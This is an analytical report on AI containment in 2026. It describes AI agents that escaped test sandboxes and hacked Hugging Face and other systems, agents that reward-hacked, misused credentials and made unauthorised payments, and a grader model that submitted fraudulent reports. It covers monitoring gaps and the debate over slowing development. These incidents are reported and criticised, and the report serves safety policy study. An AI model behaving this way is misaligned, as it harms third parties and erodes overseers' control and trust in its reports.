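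If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, safety researchers couldn't use those years to make one safe. The delay would still give billions of people several more years of life, along with whatever medicine and science narrow AI could provide. Governments would also have time to negotiate a stronger agreement. But on his view they could never let the limit lapse, and they would have to keep tightening it until it covered ordinary computers. Enforcing that would probably require the kind of surveillance that Suleyman fears. If Yampolskiy is wrong, researchers might find a way to control superintelligence in those years, and the limit could be temporary.

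### The first three questions for AI

To contain AI, people would have to control the chips needed to train a model, the file of weights that training produces, and the knowledge of how to train one. The knowledge is probably the hardest to control, because researchers have published many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change jobs.

Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable models. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably within a few months of one another in capability, so an agreement that left out any one of them would hold the others back for little benefit. Far more organisations can match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier, and their number grows as training gets cheaper.

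Other countries could probably notice a huge new data centre before it finished training a model, but they would be much less likely to notice 130 chips in an ordinary office building. Smuggling may go undetected for years, as the dispute over Megaspeed suggests. The theft of a model's weights could leave no trace until somebody used them. When a developer publishes weights, the breach is immediately visible but irreversible.

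## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The incidents did little damage, as far as is known, and none involved a superintelligence, but they are the best evidence so far on whether developers can confine their own AI systems.

| What the AI system got into | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
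|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 9–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's Claude) | From April | 30 July |
| Outside systems in a fourth case (Claude) | January | 9 September |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | 18 September |
| An Australian Medicare portal (an OpenAI agent) | June or July | 24 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

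OpenAI tested how well several new models could hack so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work on isolated virtual computers and gave them fewer safeguards than its public models have.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

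In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own, then reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and investigators linked the company's models to the attack the next day.

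OpenAI puts much of the blame on training. Its agents had learned reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), explained that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model for cheating and makes it more likely to cheat again. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

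Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Many continued the attack for days because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found the flag.

OpenAI also admits that it hadn't run its usual monitors on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, but it acknowledges that the next incident may look different.

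### Tests with an accidental internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents involving six runs. Its Claude models had been playing "capture the flag", a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The instructions told them that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a mistake that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

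In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including one the first search had missed from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

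Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how often Claude would break into a real system when it had the chance. Anthropic had selected runs in which Claude might have had internet access, not only runs in which it definitely did.

Google's incidents also happened during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that Gemini was online by mistake. Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had got into real companies' systems. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information from them. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July and has fixed all the problems it knows of. Google confirmed the incidents in September,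 after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

These failures are less alarming than OpenAI's because people had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online. People can check for an open connection before the next test. However, Irregular was also involved in incidents with models from OpenAI and Meta, so a weakness at one contractor affected several leading developers.

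### Medicare and OpenAI's 19 cases

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. The agent opened public and non-public files. The site held aggregate figures on health spending, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

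Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI told his government about the breach only in September, which he said had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports possible breaches of three other government systems.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. Forlini writes that most dated from May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Six cases that OpenAI published in September included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

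In one of the more serious cases, an agent working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. It questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then carried on. In a test on 26 June, another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. This is a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems supervise one another.

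OpenAI has published more cases than its competitors, possibly because it looked harder or disclosed more of what it found. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

### OpenAI's pause and its new safeguards

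OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a "kill switch" had also failed.

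OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI delayed the model while Altman and other company leaders were calling for slower AI development.

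OpenAI published its new safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the system automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

A halt that fast would have limited the agents in July to one or two more actions, since their 17,600 actions over five days averaged about one every 25 seconds. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack until it was over, so nobody knew to order a halt. Under rules it announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. At the July rate, agents could take about 70 more actions in that time.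 OpenAI says it eventually wants to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

Training offline also leaves a new model's behavior on the internet untested. Customers use agents there, so OpenAI still has to test that behavior before it can safely release the model.

The European Commission may soon examine these incidents. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reports that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes this kind of testing from the law. Most of the known incidents happened during such testing.

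### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

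The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Under these limits, METR had little reason to be harsh, so its doubts deserve some weight.

If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that reassurance ends when somebody trains a more capable one. METR's later work suggests that this may happen soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated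 research. Anthropic's own list of limitations in its analysis includes the possibility that dangerous capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

### Failed confinement or ordinary engineering?

OpenAI had tested its isolated computers before the July attack, but its agents still got out. Yampolskiy sees this as confirming his argument, and the escape does give developers less reason to trust confinement with more capable systems. But OpenAI had safeguards it wasn't using. When it later ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

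That is a big improvement, but it might not be enough. If, for example, one run in 100 went wrong without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, a developer that carried out a million runs would still have 100 incidents. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one incident can do, which is why Yampolskiy and people used to ordinary engineering risks can interpret the same figures so differently.

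The incidents look more encouraging when compared with early aviation, which Suleyman cites as a success for containment. AI developers found, disclosed and repaired faults before anyone suffered serious harm. OpenAI also retained containment in his sense, because it could still stop the runs and lock away the weights of the model that led the attack.

However, outsiders prompted much of this disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew about its part in it, and Google went public after a newspaper had the story. Investigators from outside the airline establish what happened in an airliner crash, whereas AI developers have mostly investigated themselves. OpenAI did let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine the July incident independently, but OpenAI's repairs did not prevent the escape in September.

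Engineers can also test a repaired aircraft knowing that its design won't change much, but AI developers release a more capable model every few months, and safeguards that contained the last one may not contain the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, before they continue a major training run. OpenAI concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The comparison with ordinary engineering therefore fits the accidental internet connections better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face.

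### Does AI act by itself?

AI agents act by themselves more than uranium, microbes or encryption software do. OpenAI had not instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents chose the target, divided up the work and kept going for days. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to resist being switched off for a similar reason.

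One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent gave it the go-ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Alignment training evidently affected the agents' behaviour, but not reliably.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found 19 actions that went beyond what its tests allowed, across 122 runs with seven models, Scientific American reports. In the clearest case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model behaved in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real software maintainer, without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer rejected the code it offered, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic replied that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions", according to CNN (2026). AISI accepts that its test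 design partly enabled the behaviour, but says it had not anticipated anything so severe.

People still set these agents' original tasks, and in the Hugging Face case the task was hacking. OpenAI says the agents were trying to pass a test, which falls short of having their own plan to escape human control. But they acted independently enough to attack a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and some continued after recognising that they probably shouldn't.

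## Proposals by AI company leaders in 2026 to slow development

Some AI company leaders came to believe that AI was advancing too fast, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought it was unrealistic to slow AI substantially. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and in November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Neither company wants to stop, and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own would probably delay the most capable systems by only a few weeks.

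### Amodei's change of mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that anyone with enough data and computing power can build powerful AI, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies held back, he said, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

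He did think a "slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could gain a few years' lead by denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, and use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He also wrote that better evidence of a concrete danger might later justify much stronger action.

By June, Amodei thought some of that evidence had arrived, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models posed serious risks to computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating such models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outsiders would have to test them, and the government could block unsafe releases. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

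In September, Amodei (2026) told the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to deliberately slow the growth of AI capability so that safeguards could keep up, which he called pacing. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

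He also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's two reasons make slowing down more urgent, but they don't address his objection that rivals would carry on. His American rivals had, however, become more willing to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a statement on pacing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the statement as a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Curi, Mills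 and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI called for a slower race a few days before Amodei did. Neither the statement nor OpenAI's call establishes what Chinese developers would do, which was the harder part of Amodei's objection.

### What Anthropic has promised and what it asks of others

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI has made the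 same commitment, and the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
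3. Every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier, meaning the most capable models.

For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period. Developers already use their newest model to write code for the next one. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, and evaluators could look for faults in the new model before the company used it to develop the next one.

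Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait and delayed one training run. The table compares Anthropic's voluntary steps with the rules Amodei wants for everyone.

| Measure | What Anthropic does voluntarily | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | Access at every leading company |
| Waiting period | 14 days, as an experiment | 60–90 days at first |
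| Delayed training | Put off its next model by at least six weeks | No fixed delay, but the government could block unsafe training |
| Decision to stop a model | Anthropic's own | The government's, if the company won't |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident.

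No law requires Anthropic to take these steps, so it could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead. Its own waiting period is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for the law, which shows how little even a willing company will do without such a law. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make its American rivals wait too.

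Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any rule that would give companies immunity from lawsuits merely for complying with AI legislation.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

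Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Yampolskiy has argued much the same for years, but he concludes that nobody should build such a system, while Altman and Brockman hope to approach it in stages.

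They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each actual next word. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower score is better.

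Unlike a limit on training operations, a perplexity limit would not go out of date as algorithms improved, because perplexity reflects what a model has learned, however much computing the developer used. Developers track a closely related number during training, so they could stop a run when that number reached the limit.

But perplexity is a poor guide to how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small language model, which nobody would call superintelligent, predicted the next word better than people did. Training can also make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they had learned to cheat for high scores, which a perplexity test would not have revealed. Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still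 monitor what models do, which seems a better test.

Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle but fair about the proposal so far, because no model can exceed a limit until someone sets a number.

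### Opponents and obstacles

ABC News reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. In June 2025, before the 2026 proposals, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a conference in Paris that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says and argued that the safe way to develop AI is in the open. Huang has a financial interest in the matter, since slower development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic lobbies for export controls that cost Nvidia sales.

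The US administration has supported parts of the plan. Amodei credits the White House with an accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But neither requires companies to slow down, and President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei wants Congress to pass a strong national law and let states pass stricter ones.

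Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

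The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, since courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by companies are seldom enough. The threat of such lawsuits could still discourage companies from negotiating limits among themselves. This threat matters much less for legislation, because companies that all obey the same law have not conspired.

Competition with China limits how far Amodei will go in slowing development. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial advantage in computing. Amodei wants to use some of that advantage for safety while tightening export controls to preserve the rest. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, but he gave no details.

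The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France helped to launch on 9 November, also lacks important signatories. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, The Next Web reported that month. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

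### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Slowing down would give people more time to decide how much power AI should have, a question on which company leaders also disagree. On 25 November Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases people should do so. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

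Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

The opinions of some employees don't establish what Anthropic intends to do, and Altman and Wang both work for its competitors. Amodei's distinction is also sound in cases like self-driving cars, which make life-critical decisions while legislators still set the speed limit. The distinction is harder to draw when officials approve whatever an AI system recommends because checking it would take too long. AI would then be making many of the government's decisions, even though nobody had voted to let it govern. Neither a waiting period nor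 a limit on perplexity would prevent that, because it could happen with models that companies have already released.

### Is pacing too weak?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers two milestones, first when AI fully automates AI research and then when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

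| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These median estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

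Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. They can test ideas on existing models and then use better methods when the training run starts. Lifland would therefore rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety has improved enough.

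Lifland also thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an American slowdown can't make the risk very small without an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

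Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices because good researchers want to work for responsible companies. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to race too. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them justifies speeding up AI development.

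Some supporters of pacing never wanted much delay. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, said he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). They expect AI progress to accelerate enormously if nobody intervenes, and they want it to accelerate less. A company could meet that standard and still develop AI faster than it did in 2026, when existing safeguards had already failed.

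In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that safe AI is possible, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He could also reply to Lifland that small steps prepare companies for larger ones. Lifland partly agrees, since he thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice and supports Amodei's first three principles. But if AI research is about to accelerate as much as both men expect, companies may have little time to practise.

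### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement that goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be built safely. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, an amount that about 290 H100 chips could complete in 100 days. They would monitor runs above 10^22 operations and move large groups of AI chips into places that inspectors could watch. People could keep using today's AI models.

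The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. This addresses a weakness of simpler limits on computing, which become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in about two and a half years. At threefold progress, it would take a little over four. Slowing research would make the limit last longer, but forbidden research would be much harder for inspectors to find than chips. Programmers testing a new algorithm on a few machines look like programmers in any other office, so this part of the treaty would be hard to verify, as the ban on biological weapons is.

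MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the world would miss out on some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could expose sensitive information and that the agreement could give authoritarian governments new opportunities. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence would be more dangerous.

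The treaty suits the danger it is meant to prevent better than Amodei's plan does, because a delay of a few months is little use if researchers need many years. But the treaty also needs far more cooperation. Amodei's five principles need only an act of Congress, whereas a halt without China would mainly hold back the countries that obeyed it. Supporters of the treaty can still back Amodei's legislation, since embedded evaluators and compulsory testing would give governments experience that treaty inspectors could use.

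### What those who hold back give up

A company that holds back alone gives up part of its lead. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead. OpenAI says its September pause also came "at a real competitive cost". But investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have thought that better security justified a six-week delay, or that six weeks wouldn't make much difference, but a two-year delay would test their support far more.

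If a law or treaty made every company wait, none would fall behind, but all would earn less while the limits lasted. Governments would have more to lose, because they hope AI will make their countries richer and their armies stronger. The NPT made a similar sacrifice easier by letting its members keep civilian nuclear power. MIRI's treaty would let countries keep existing AI, but it couldn't offer the advantages they expect from more capable AI.

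A delay would also postpone any cures AI might find. Amodei is reluctant to stop partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A year's delay would then mean a million more deaths, or about one in every 8,000 people alive. Judged by lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Even if AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold would be only 0.125 percentage points. Amodei and Lifland both think careful research would reduce the risk by much more than that. By this calculation, a delay is worthwhile only if researchers use the time well and less careful developers don't use it to catch up.

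## Why people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building AI, but more slowly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concludes that the dispute was not about the facts.

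Coxon thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI, whereas Amodei in 2025 put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. But most people would refuse to board a plane with even a 25% chance of crashing, so the gap between these estimates can't fully explain why one man left and the other stayed.

### Time horizon

A small yearly risk of losing control of AI adds up, just as a small yearly risk of nuclear war does. The table shows the chance that people still control AI if the yearly risk stays at 1%, halves every year or doubles every year.

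| Yearly risk | In control after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Starts at 1% and halves | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the yearly risk from AI is constant, someone planning for the next ten years could reasonably call AI manageable, while someone thinking about the next century could call it doomed, because the same yearly risk accumulates over time.

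If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to only about 2%, so the chance of never losing control is about 98%. Eventual failure can also be certain but too distant to matter in practice. If the risk were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, control would be certain to fail eventually, but failure would not become more likely than not for roughly 10^30 years. A proof that control must eventually fail is therefore alarming only if it also shows that failure will come fairly soon.

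Suleyman and Yampolskiy both think the work of controlling AI never ends, so time horizon explains less of their disagreement than it might seem to. They disagree more about whether people can keep lowering the yearly risk.

Developers can reduce the risk from a particular model. In tests, OpenAI's safeguards made its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and METR thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because those models couldn't do enough harm.

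Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the New York City Council in October that the ability to notice misaligned AI was "already quite poor" and would soon get much worse. He pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Coxon told the same hearing that AI now writes most of the code at the AI companies and that people no longer check it very carefully.

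Kokotajlo and Coxon both campaign for stricter rules, but METR's review supports the same view. The evidence from 2026 fits a rising risk better than a falling one, at least while capabilities grow this quickly. It can't establish what the risk will be in 2050. For the risk to halve every year, developers would probably have to hold capabilities steady long enough to fix the faults they find.

### Burden of proof

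At the same hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer didn't know, and said it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

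Who has to prove their case can matter more than the estimate of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is too low to stop anyone if critics have to show that a catastrophe is likely, but far too high if builders have to show that one is very unlikely.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). By Dwyer's standard, that admission alone would rule out training a superintelligence today. But Dwyer did not say who would judge whether a company's case was strong enough, and a company that judges its own case can meet almost any standard.

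Governments require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but they usually let a software company release a program without approval, and a customer who is harmed has to prove it afterwards. Yampolskiy wants something like the drug rule for superintelligence. Suleyman's rule, "if we can't align it we should not build it", could fit either approach, because it doesn't specify whether a developer may go ahead when nobody knows if alignment is possible.

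Requiring builders to prove that an AI system will never do harm amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that about a complicated system. A ban also withholds whatever good the system would have done. But requiring critics to prove the danger may mean waiting for the disaster. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on critics when people can undo a mistake, as with an AI system that writes bad advertisements, and on builders when they can't, as with a superintelligence.

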